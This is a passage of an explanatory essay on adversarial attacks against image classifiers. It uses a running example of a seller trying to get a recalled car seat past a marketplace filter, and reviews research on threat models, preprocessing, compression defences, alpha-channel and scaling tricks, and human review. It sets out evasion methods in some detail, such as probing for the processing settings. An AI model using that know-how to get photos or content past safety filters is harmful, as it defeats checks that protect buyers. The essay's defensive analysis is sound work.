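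This case comes close to requiring an indistinguishable perturbation. The honest seller is more likely to glance at a small preview than to compare two full-sized versions, so the edit only needs to go unnoticed, which is easier. If one photo is hard to alter discreetly, the rival can wait for another. The rival also has simpler options, such as reporting the listing to the marketplace as a recalled seat, which requires no access to anyone's photos. An invisible edit would mainly delay discovery, because the honest seller might receive several rejections before suspecting the tool. An appeal would solve the problem if a staff member looked at the photo and saw a legal seat.

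### The fallen stop sign

In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where a motivated attacker would have to make an indistinguishable change, and found no compelling example. They accept that a less noticeable attack can be easier to deny and may keep working for longer, but an attacker who can't make an invisible edit can still use a visible one or start from another image.

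Researchers' most common example was a stop sign altered subtly so that self-driving cars misread it. Gilmer and colleagues reply that the attacker could put a bag over the sign, cover it with a picture of another sign, or knock it over. Knocking it over takes no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle and in any light, whereas a subtle edit takes expertise and may not transfer to the model in the car. Signs also blow over in the wind, so designers have to plan for missing signs anyway.

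The comparison leaves out that the subtle attack could last longer. Human drivers and road crews can easily see that a sign has fallen, so someone may soon put it back up, while a sign that only cars misread could stay in place for months. But an attacker who just wants to cause a crash at one junction may not need that long.

Licence plates are closer to a case that requires subtle changes, because a driver might want a plate that speed cameras misread but that looks normal to a police officer. Gilmer and colleagues object that people can review the camera's photos and that anyone wrongly fined can go to court, so a misread plate may only lead to a human check. The driver would be better off using something that also defeats a human reviewer, such as simulated mud or a spray meant to overexpose the plate in photographs.

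In most of these examples, a submitter has little reason to make an edit invisible, because either a person checks the model's answer, so fooling the model isn't enough, or nobody looks at the image at all. Invisibility is valuable when a person sees the image and would react to a visible edit but leaves the decision to the model, as with the insurer whose adjuster trusts the model. Even then, the person usually has no original to compare with, so the edited picture only has to avoid looking suspicious.

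Phishing is a useful test of this argument because the victim looks at the attacker's page and often knows the logo it imitates. The attacker needs a logo that looks right to the victim but evades a detector that searches for copied logos. LogoMorph, a set of attacks that Apruzzese, Conti and Wang helped to develop, is based on the observation that users can overlook large visible changes to a logo if the changes are content-preserving, that is, if the logo keeps its meaning.

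Gilmer and colleagues allowed that a realistic case for invisibility might appear later. Even then, they would want researchers to study the other kinds of change, several of which real attackers were already using in 2018. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) reached a similar view, describing it as unclear how the standard threat model applies to deployed vision systems.

### Errors that need no perturbation

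The seller may not need to edit anything. In the simplest method, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary images and hopes the model gets one wrong. Any model with a test error above zero is vulnerable to it. Many defences against small perturbations increase this error, which makes a defended model more vulnerable to the attack than an undefended one.

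Suppose the marketplace's filter misses 5% of ordinary photos of the seat, and the marketplace suspends an account after five rejections. If each new photo has an independent chance of getting through, the seller succeeds within five uploads about 23% of the time. The defended ImageNet models that Bunzel analysed were 8.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary ones. If the marketplace trained its filter in the same way to resist faint noise, and the miss rate rose by that amount to 13.5%, the seller's chance of getting an ordinary photo through would rise to about 52%.

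Gilmer and colleagues point to people who did this for fun. The phone app Not Hotdog told users whether a photo showed a hot dog, and Twitter users posted pictures it got wrong, including photos of a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot dog costume. They presumably had no special knowledge of machine learning, and they had no access to the model beyond its answers.

Gilmer and colleagues also tested a strong defence, by Mądry and colleagues, outside its budget. The defence had withstood many attacks on MNIST's handwritten digits within an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. Gilmer's team did not change any pixel that was brighter than 0.7 or within two steps of one that was, but changed the rest as much as they liked. The digits stayed readable, and the defence's robust accuracy was 0%. In another test, they drew a line across the digit at a random angle. They needed a median of six queries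 to find a line that caused an error, and they used no knowledge of the model or its training data.

Handwritten digits on a black background are much simpler than photos of car seats, so neither number would apply to marketplace photos. The changes were also so large that an ℓp budget big enough to include them would also include images of other digits, so enlarging the budget is not a sensible way to cover this kind of attack.

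Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper, explained in it why he disagreed with part of this reasoning. In his view, a model's error rate on ordinary test images matters most when nobody is attacking. For security, it also matters whether errors are easy to find, repeat reliably and are shared by many models. An edit that works on almost every photo is more useful to an attacker than the same model's scattered mistakes, even if such edits make up a tiny share of all possible images. He thought researchers should choose a defence by estimating how often attackers will be present. In one published comparison, a defence called adversarial logit pairing was better than no defence only if attackers who followed the specified threat model were present at least 7.1% of the time.

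His point is good against anyone who measures security by ordinary accuracy alone, but it doesn't remove the test set attack. It means the choice of defence depends on how often attackers appear and what they do, and experiments on models can't determine either.

### What attackers have done

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm from AI systems, for evidence that attackers use the methods researchers study. They found no real incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or involved gradients.

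They then obtained data from a cybersecurity company's deep learning detector for phishing websites. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 samples, so experts had to sort them by hand. The vast majority differed from anything in the detector's training data. The team examined a small subset of the rest and found tricks that attackers had known for decades, but no sign that anyone had computed a gradient.

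This sample could easily have missed optimised attacks. The 9,000 pages were ones the detector was unsure about, so they wouldn't have included a phishing page that it confidently accepted. A successful optimised attack often makes a model confidently wrong, as the squares of noise by Karmon and colleagues did. The data are better evidence that simple tricks still cause trouble than that sophisticated ones are absent.

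Apruzzese and colleagues also studied a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on what they knew about phishing. A real attacker might prefer the faster method, although it would rank worse in papers that count only queries. Of 88 papers on attacks and defences that appeared at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave any cost in money, and none measured the human work.

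The seller's effort is similarly hard to measure in queries. A seller might spend a weekend learning to run a transfer attack, or two minutes taking five more photos.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a later paper on network intrusion, repeats the claim that there is no concrete evidence of real attackers using gradients to evade detection. It cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this, so it does not add an independent search for such evidence.

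*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) reviewed eight cases that others had presented as practical or real-world attacks. Most came from a public list kept by MITRE, an American research organisation. The review left out cases without a detailed source and those that relied on human effort alone.

| Target | What happened | Main reservation |
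|---|---|---|
| Malware scanner | Outsiders added text from the scanner's whitelist to malicious files | They disclosed it to the company |
| Translation service | Researchers copied a model by querying it | Building a new one may be as easy |
| Face recognition company | A badly configured server exposed code and training data | Ordinary security had already failed |
| Face recognition system | Researchers wore a printed pattern on a hat | The pattern draws attention |
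| Spam filter | Outsiders built a substitute and ran a transfer attack | Other parts of the filter still worked |
| Chinese tax office | Fraudsters passed face checks with stolen photos and deepfakes | Other identity checks could have prevented it |
| Google Search | Google accused Microsoft's Bing of copying its results | Nobody needed machine learning |
| Speaker verification | Researchers played a sound while someone spoke | It needed a known room and distance |

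Only the tax office case is a malicious attack on an image system with reported losses. The fraudsters animated other people's photos to make them seem to respond to the system's prompts, and obtained $77 million through false invoices. The animated photos were adversarial examples under the broad definition, but Raff and colleagues mention no perturbation optimised against the face recognition model. The fraudsters presented a convincing face, which might have fooled a human official too.

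The spam filter is the clearest example of a transfer attack on a commercial product, and it shows that the method can work outside a laboratory. It doesn't show that criminals have used the method, because the people who found the weakness reported it. The review selected eight prominent cases rather than surveying fraud, so it provides little evidence of how common any kind of attack is.

### What practitioners allow outsiders to do

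Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 271 people who work with AI what outsiders could reach in their systems (*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, 2023). The anonymous questionnaire had 43 questions and covered access to training data, the model and its outputs. They wanted to compare this access with what researchers assume in six common types of attack.

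Outsiders could generally either submit inputs and see the outputs, or do neither. All six types of attack were possible somewhere in the sample, but researchers often assumed too much in the attacker's favor. Those studying black-box attacks tended to assume more queries than real systems allow. Since some attacks need only a few queries, Grosse and colleagues don't conclude that these systems are safe.

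The team recruited volunteers through personal contacts, social media, LinkedIn and online groups for AI workers, so the sample may not represent the industry. The questions about access measure the opportunity for attacks, not how often they happen. Grosse and colleagues cite an earlier survey of theirs in which practitioners reported evasion attacks. They add that, according to recent work, real attacks don't currently need the complexity of academic ones. Saying that no gradient attacks are known therefore doesn't rule out other known attacks.

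The marketplace fits the survey's pattern fairly well, because anyone with an account can submit photos and see the decisions, but can't do so thousands of times.

### What missing reports can show

Attacks might be going unrecognised. Anderson (2021), in *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice*, cites a survey in which almost 90% of companies and government bodies said they weren't equipped to protect their models. Such an organisation may not investigate why its classifier misread a photo. If the edit is faint, there is nothing obvious to find, so the mistake looks like any other.

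Suppose each successful attack has a 1% chance of ending up in a public database with its method correctly identified, though nobody knows whether that figure is right. If there had been 20 successful attacks, the chance that the database contained none of them would be about 82%. With 200, it would be about 13%. Finding no attacks in the database is therefore decent evidence that there haven't been thousands, but weak evidence that there haven't been a few dozen.

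Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty. They write that real attackers may compute gradients after all, "but we cannot prove it (yet)", and call for research on recognising adversarial examples after the fact.

Their better argument, which doesn't depend on the missing reports, is that attackers have little reason to put more resources into sophisticated methods when crude ones demonstrably work. Poor detection weakens this argument somewhat, because crude attacks are easier to spot and are therefore overrepresented among known cases, but they do still succeed.

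Ready-made tools could make attacks cheaper. Half of the 88 papers that Apruzzese and colleagues examined came with public source code, so a competent programmer can often run a published attack without rebuilding it. According to a security practitioner they quote, the main expense for criminals is building a tool that produces many different attacks with no obvious feature in common, not computing the adversarial example. Once such a tool exists, though, other people can use it at little extra cost, much as they already use software that disguises malware.

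A seller would use even a free tool only if it worked better than taking another photo. If the filter often failed on odd angles and poor light, another photo would work at least as well. The tool would become more attractive if the marketplace fixed those failures. Raff and colleagues argue more generally that if companies improve only their ordinary security and accuracy, an adversarial attack eventually becomes the easiest way in. They consider the risk especially high for governments, banks and companies whose models end up inside other companies' products.

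Raff and colleagues recommend checking a random sample of decisions by hand, which would let the marketplace put an upper limit on the share of successful attacks without having to identify any attack. If staff examined 3,000 randomly chosen uploads and found no missed seats, the marketplace could be about 95% confident that fewer than one upload in 1,000 contained a missed seat. This works even for invisible edits, because the staff only have to recognise the seat.

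That limit can help to decide whether adversarial training is worthwhile. In the cost model of Raff and colleagues, A is the ordinary model's accuracy, z is the accuracy lost through robust training, and p is the share of inputs that are attacks. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model and that the robust model handles attacked inputs as well as any others. If all errors cost the same and training is free, the two models break even when

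z = A · p

If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and attacks make up 1% of inputs, the robust model is worth using only if it loses no more than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy. Bunzel's figures imply that the ordinary ImageNet models average 81.6% accuracy and that the robust ones lose 8.5 points, so attacks would have to make up more than 10% of uploads to justify the defence.

The defended models in that comparison classified only 46.7% of attacked images correctly. At this lower accuracy, if a missed attack is 100 times as bad as an ordinary error, the defence is worth using when at least one upload in 550 is an attack. An audit of 3,000 uploads that found no missed seats would suggest that attacks are rarer than that. If the marketplace considered a missed attack 1,000 times as bad, the threshold would be about one in 5,500, and it would need a much larger audit to tell whether attacks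 are that common. Both thresholds assume that attackers stay within the 4/255 budget of the robustness test.

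## From upload to decision: processing, detection and human review

The marketplace's software processes the seller's photo before it reaches the classifier. In most of the experiments described so far, researchers gave the edited image directly to a model, so their success rates don't show how much of an edit would remain after a real upload.

### The path of an uploaded photo

The table lists the steps a photo might go through in the marketplace's system. Real systems may order the steps differently or leave some out.

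| Step | What can stop the edit | What the attacker needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Saving and decoding | Rounding removes changes smaller than half a colour step | Which file formats the site accepts |
| Cropping | Anything near the border disappears | How much the software cuts off |
| Resizing | Opposite changes to neighbouring pixels cancel out | The final size and the resizing method |
| Compression | Coarse rounding removes fine detail | The format and quality setting |
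| Classifier | It may differ from the model the attacker used | The weights, or a similar model |
| Automatic checks | They may flag the photo | What the checks measure |
| Human review | A person recognises the seat | Which photos reach a person |

Part of an edit can disappear when the seller saves the file, because common formats store colours in whole steps while attack programs usually work with fractions. Saving removes a change from 120 to 120.3 but keeps one from 120 to 128. An edit with an ℓ2 norm of 0.1, spread evenly over a 224-by-224-pixel photo, changes each value by only 0.07 of a step, so saving the photo erases the whole edit.

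Cropping is a particular risk for background edits. Cutting a photo from 256 to 224 pixels across removes 23% of its area, all at the edges. A square of noise in the very corner, like some that Karmon and colleagues made, would lose about two-thirds of its area.

Resizing can remove an edit without cropping the photo. Suppose the software halves the photo's width and height by averaging each block of 2×2 pixels, and the four values in one block are all 100. An edit of +8, −8, +8, −8 makes them 108, 92, 108 and 92. Their average is still 100, so the edit is gone. If the attacker instead adds 8 to all four, the average is 108 and the edit survives. The two edits have the same ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms, so a perturbation budget in either norm allows both or neither.

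Some software uses nearest-neighbour resizing, which keeps one pixel from each block and discards the rest. If it keeps the first pixel, both edits produce 108, and the other three changes have no effect. The attacker therefore needs to know the resizing method as well as the final size.

JPEG compression splits a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a mix of patterns, from a flat tone to a fine checkerboard. It then rounds the amount of each pattern, usually more coarsely for the fine ones. If an edit adds 7 units of a fine pattern to a block that had none, and the quality setting rounds that pattern to multiples of 20, the 7 becomes 0. But if the block already had 9 units, which would round to 0, adding 2 brings it to 11, which rounds to 20. An attacker who knows the rounding can sometimes use it to enlarge a small change.

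### Four attacks after compression

In *How stealthy is stealthy?*, Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) tested whether black-box edits survive JPEG compression, escape an automatic detector and look unaltered to people. They edited photos of cats to make one target model, ResNet152V2, classify them as dogs. The attacker could see the model's confidence scores. For the compression and detection tests, they made 150 samples per attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, or about 25 colour steps.

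The researchers compared their attack, ECLIPSE, with three existing ones. SimBA changes individual pixels, SimBA-DCT adds wave patterns, and Square Attack overlays coloured squares. ECLIPSE estimates a gradient from the scores and blurs it, so that neighbouring pixels tend to change in the same direction. It also uses a substitute model to choose which parts of the photo to test.

An example counted as surviving if compression lowered the model's confidence in "dog" by less than 0.05. The last column comes from a survey that used a smaller perturbation budget of 0.05.

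| Attack | Survived compression | Lost less than 0.3 | Detector's AUC | Rated unaltered or slightly visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECLIPSE | 18.67% | 89.33% | 0.50 | 62.55% |
| Square Attack | 15.33% | 26.67% | 0.96 | 8.94% |
| SimBA | 2.00% | 4.00% | 0.63 | 27.23% |
| SimBA-DCT | 1.33% | 4.67% | 0.73 | 82.34% |

The survival rates correspond to 28, 23, 3 and 2 images. The five-image gap between the first two attacks could easily be chance, but both clearly did better than the two versions of SimBA. Both also change groups of neighbouring pixels, as the +8 block above does. When Panebianco and colleagues removed the blurring from ECLIPSE, only one image in 150 survived.

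In their conclusion, they report that ECLIPSE achieved "adversarial success" after compression in 89% of cases. That figure is the share of images for which the model's confidence fell by less than 0.3, and the model may no longer have answered "dog" for some of them. ECLIPSE stops as soon as the confidence exceeds 0.5. If an image just above that threshold lost 0.15, the median loss, its confidence would fall to about 0.35, and another category might then have the highest score.

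An attacker who expected compression could continue past 0.5 to leave a margin, but this may be unnecessary if they can query the whole system, because its outputs already include the effects of compression. If the marketplace accepts the seller's edited photo, the edit has survived the processing. A seller using a transfer attack has no such assurance, because they prepare the edit offline. ECLIPSE would be impractical for the seller because it needed the model's scores and a median of 8,125 queries.

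### A detector and a survey

To test detection, Panebianco and colleagues converted each image into a spectrum that shows how much coarse and fine detail it contains, then trained a simple classifier for each attack to separate edited images from originals. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen edited image a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen original. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

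The detector recognised Square Attack very well but was no better than chance at recognising ECLIPSE, finding only 1% of the ECLIPSE edits. Its accuracy against ECLIPSE was still 87%, because the test contained many more originals than edited images and the detector labelled nearly everything as original. A marketplace that looked only at accuracy could mistakenly think this detector worked.

Panebianco and colleagues describe ECLIPSE's result as perfect stealthiness, but they tested only one kind of detector on one kind of feature. The detection results for the other attacks may be optimistic, because each detector was trained on examples of the attack it was meant to detect.

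The survey asked 127 people to rate how altered each image looked, from 0 (not altered) to 3 (very much visible), and included unaltered photos. SimBA-DCT's ratings were close to those of the unaltered photos, and 82.34% were 0 or 1. ECLIPSE came second with 62.55%. More than half of the participants rated the edits from SimBA and Square Attack as very much visible.

A rating of 1 means "slightly visible", so the last column doesn't measure how many people saw nothing. Participants who hadn't heard of adversarial examples gave higher ratings to all images, including the unaltered ones. The researchers shared the survey through a student mailing list and social media, and inferred that most participants were under 30.

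The three tests are hard to combine because the survey used a perturbation budget of 0.05, half the 0.1 used for the compression and detection tests. More people might have noticed ECLIPSE's edits at 0.1, and fewer of the edits might have survived JPEG compression at 0.05.

### Attackers who account for processing

A label-only attacker wastes a query if the software turns two of their trial images into the same processed image. In *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022) measured how much this weakens attacks, and how much of the lost effectiveness an attacker can recover by learning which processing the system uses.

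For cropping and resizing, their attacker first shrinks the photo to the size the classifier reads and runs an ordinary attack on the small copy. The attacker then calculates the smallest change to the full-sized photo that produces the altered small copy. In the 2×2 example, the smallest way to raise the average by 8 is to raise all four values by 8, which gives an ℓ2 norm of 16 steps. Raising one value by 32 would raise the average by the same amount but give twice the norm.

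This shortcut doesn't work with rounding or JPEG compression, because they limit the values the classifier can receive. Instead, the attacker applies the same processing to each trial image before submitting it, and uses a smooth approximation of that processing to compute how to change the original photo.

The table shows the average ℓ2 norm of the perturbation that HopSkipJump, a label-only attack, needed to change a ResNet-18's prediction. A smaller norm means a stronger attack.

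| Processing | Attacker unaware | Attacker aware |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | — |
| Crop from 256 to 224 pixels | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Nearest-neighbour resize from 1,024 to 224 | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Bilinear resize from 1,024 to 224 | 25.5 | 6.0 |
| Rounding to 16 levels per colour | 9.7 | 3.1 |
| JPEG at quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |
| Compression by a neural network | 25.1 | 15.8 |

The aware attacker needed a smaller edit with either JPEG or rounding to 16 levels than with no processing. This may be because a small change that crosses a rounding threshold can become a much larger change in the classifier's input.

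Sitawarin and colleagues report that processing makes unaware attacks up to seven times less effective, which matches the increase in ℓ2 norm from 3.6 to 25.5. But part of that increase comes from the difference in photo size. A norm of 3.6 on a 224-pixel photo is a typical change of 2.4 steps per colour value, and 25.5 on a 1,024-pixel photo is 3.7 steps, so the noise is only about one and a half times as strong at each pixel. With nearest-neighbour resizing, the typical change is 2.4 steps with or without the processing.

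They also report that aware attacks are as effective as attacks on the model alone. That is roughly true for most of the single steps above, but much less so for several steps in sequence. For QEBA, a targeted attack, awareness of nearest-neighbour resizing cut the average norm from 90.5 to 19.4. When the system resized, cropped and rounded to whole colour steps, awareness cut it only from 122.4 to 97.9. With JPEG instead of this rounding, it fell from 283.1 to 153.7. Ordinary photo processing can therefore still considerably hinder a label-only attacker who knows exactly what it does.

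An attacker can discover the processing by testing guesses:

1. Find two images that differ by one colour step in one pixel but receive different labels. This takes about 40 queries.
2. Guess a processing step, and alter both images in a way that the step would completely undo. If the guess is a 16-pixel crop, for example, repaint only the outer 16 pixels.
3. Submit the altered images. If the guess is right, both labels stay the same. If it is wrong, at least one label will probably change, because both images are so close to the boundary.

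Sitawarin and colleagues tried this on public models hosted by Hugging Face, whose published settings let them check their answers. They needed about 49 queries on average to identify a common resizing setting, 52 for a crop and 70 for a JPEG setting. Identifying the resizing setting without a list of common sizes took 632 queries. Once attackers know the settings, they can use them for any number of photos.

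Even 49 queries would be too many for the seller if the marketplace suspends accounts after five rejections, because the classifier accepts some images near its decision boundary and rejects others. The seller might get some of the same information from the listing page without those queries. If the page displays the processed copy of a photo, the seller can download it and read its dimensions and JPEG settings. This would help only if the classifier receives the same copy.

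### Compression as a defence

If ordinary processing weakens adversarial edits, a defender might deliberately add more of it. This defense, called adversarial purification, processes each image to remove a possible attack before the image reaches the classifier. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested a version that compresses and decompresses the image, using JPEG and neural-network codecs (programs that compress and restore images). Some of the neural codecs are designed to stay close to the original pixels, while others are designed for realism and fill in lost detail with plausible texture, such as new leaves on a tree.

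The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 4/255. In the middle column, the attacker has the classifier's weights but ignores the codec. The last column shows accuracy under the strongest attack that accounted for the codec. Hyperprior and HiFiC are related codecs with low and high realism, respectively, and CRDR's realism is adjustable.

| Codec | Unedited photos | Attacker ignores the codec | Strongest adaptive attack |
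|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 70.3% | 65.7% | 5.2% |
| Hyperprior | 78.7% | 48.8% | 1.0% |
| HiFiC | 61.5% | 59.5% | 11.8% |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.0% | 44.9% | 16.3% |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.7% | 59.8% | 34.5% |

When an attacker accounts for JPEG compression, the classifier gets almost every photo wrong, so compression looks like an excellent defence only against attackers who ignore it.

Even a white-box test can make a defence look stronger than it is, as happened with the Hyperprior codec. When the researchers computed gradients through the codec itself, accuracy stayed at 78.8%. In a separate test, random numbers worked about as well as those gradients, so the gradients contained no useful information. The researchers then trained another neural network to imitate the codec and used its gradients instead, which reduced accuracy to 1.0%.

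Repeating the compression has a similar effect. In a test at 8/255, a system that applied JPEG 50 times kept 67.9% accuracy when the attacker computed gradients through all 50 rounds, but only 7.1% when the attacker computed them through a single round.

Räber and colleagues conclude that realism makes a codec harder to attack. Their comparison of two CRDR settings supports this, since the settings differ only in realism. However, most of their attacks ran for just ten steps of PGD. On a sample of 5,000 photos, 400 steps reduced the accuracy of high-realism CRDR at 4/255 from 36.1% to 19.2%, compared with 7.7% for the low-realism setting. Realism still gave an advantage, but the codec had little robustness left. By comparison, the adversarially trained Swin-L that Reznik and colleagues tested had 62.3% accuracy under AutoAttack at the same budget.

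Räber and colleagues also added the CRDR codec to 11 leading RobustBench models that already had adversarial training. Accuracy fell for every model, both on unedited photos and under attack. They suggest that the codec may discard details these models rely on.

*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) found similar results for web shops. It tested low-compute transformations on full-sized shop pages that AI agents read. With JPEG compression at quality 60, accuracy was 40.0% when the attacker didn't know about the defence and 8.3% when the attacker adapted to it. With added noise, accuracy fell from 39.6% to 12.1%. The margins of error for the higher figures are roughly ten percentage points either way, but both drops are larger.

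*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that the workaround from Carlini and colleagues, which ignores the processing when computing gradients, works on JPEG and simple blurring because they change the picture little. It works much less well against diffusion purifiers, which add noise to an image and then generate a cleaner version of it. These purifiers are still not safe, since *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) describes randomised purifiers as particularly susceptible to attackers who compute the gradients accurately. Diffusion purifiers are also slow. Räber and colleagues report that one took over an hour to process 100 images, compared with 1.5 seconds for CRDR.

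These adaptive attacks mostly assume access that the seller lacks. Even weak processing can help against attackers who see only the classifier's label. Sitawarin and colleagues cite findings that a little random noise impeded all the label-only attacks of the time. The marketplace could reasonably keep its resizing and compression for this reason, as long as it doesn't rely on them if the classifier's weights leak.

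### When the viewer and the model receive different pictures

Formats such as PNG can store each pixel's opacity in an alpha channel, alongside its colour. Display software blends each partly transparent pixel with the page behind it. If a pixel's stored colour is black and its opacity is 50%, a person sees mid-grey on a white page, while a model that discards the alpha channel receives black. When opacity varies across the image, the person and the model can receive quite different pictures.

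Xia and Chen (2025) found in *AlphaDog* that 98 of the 100 image recognition models they examined discard the alpha channel. In a separate test, all 20 participants identified the picture meant for human viewers and noticed nothing wrong. The method works only in greyscale areas, because a single opacity value can't change the balance between red, green and blue. It also depends on the background colour, and traces of the hidden picture may appear against a different colour.

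The system checks one picture and shows buyers another. A perturbation budget on colour values can't describe this gap, because the stored colours could be those of an ordinary photo that the model classifies correctly. Adversarial training wouldn't fix the error, because it comes from the mismatch between the two pictures.

Xia and Chen propose a detector that compares the image the model processes with what a viewer would see on each of 256 grey backgrounds. It flags the file if the brightness values in any of these pairs overlap by less than 5%. The detector correctly classified all 1,000 ordinary PNG files and all 1,000 attack files. But many ordinary PNG photos have no transparency, so the test may not show how often harmless transparent images would cause false alarms.

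A simpler option is for the marketplace to blend every upload with a fixed background, delete the alpha channel, and use the resulting copy for the classifier, the listing and any staff review. Buyers and the model would then receive the same colours, whatever the original file contained.

Resizing can create a similar gap, because a large photo may contain pixels that form a different picture when software shrinks it. Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2022) found in *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* that most existing defences against this are ineffective when the attacker also exploits weaknesses in the classifier. Staff who review a suspicious listing should therefore see both the full-sized photo and the small copy given to the classifier.

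### What a reviewer can catch

As in a random audit of uploads, reviewers only have to recognise the car seat. The marketplace should therefore ask them whether the photo shows it, not whether someone has altered the photo. Spotting alterations is harder, and the survey by Panebianco and colleagues suggests that people without specialist knowledge would also suspect many genuine photos of being altered.

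Survey detection rates are a poor guide to how alert reviewers would be. In the survey for *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, each participant saw ten photos in five versions, one unedited and four edited at different budgets. Forty of the 50 images were edited, whereas hardly any would be on a marketplace. People who expect most images to be edited will flag more of them, so the results also need to include how often participants flagged the unedited versions.

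*SCOOTER* allows that comparison because each participant rates both real and edited images. The marketplace could adapt *SCOOTER*'s attention checks by occasionally placing known photos of the recalled seat in its reviewers' queue. The share they missed would measure how reliable human review is during normal work.

If staff review only appeals, they see only photos that the classifier rejected. They miss successful adversarial edits, because the classifier accepts those photos and nobody appeals. Staff therefore also need to review some accepted listings, and an automatic detector can help choose them.

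Suppose the marketplace receives 100,000 uploads a day, of which 20 contain an adversarial edit. A detector that catches 90% of these edits and flags 1% of honest photos would send about 1,018 photos to staff, only 18 of them edited. Rejecting all 1,018 automatically would be unfair to 1,000 honest sellers, but at ten seconds per photo, a person could check them in under three hours. If the edits resembled ECLIPSE's and the detector did no better than chance, staff would find just as many edited photos by checking 1,018 accepted photos at random as by checking the flagged ones.
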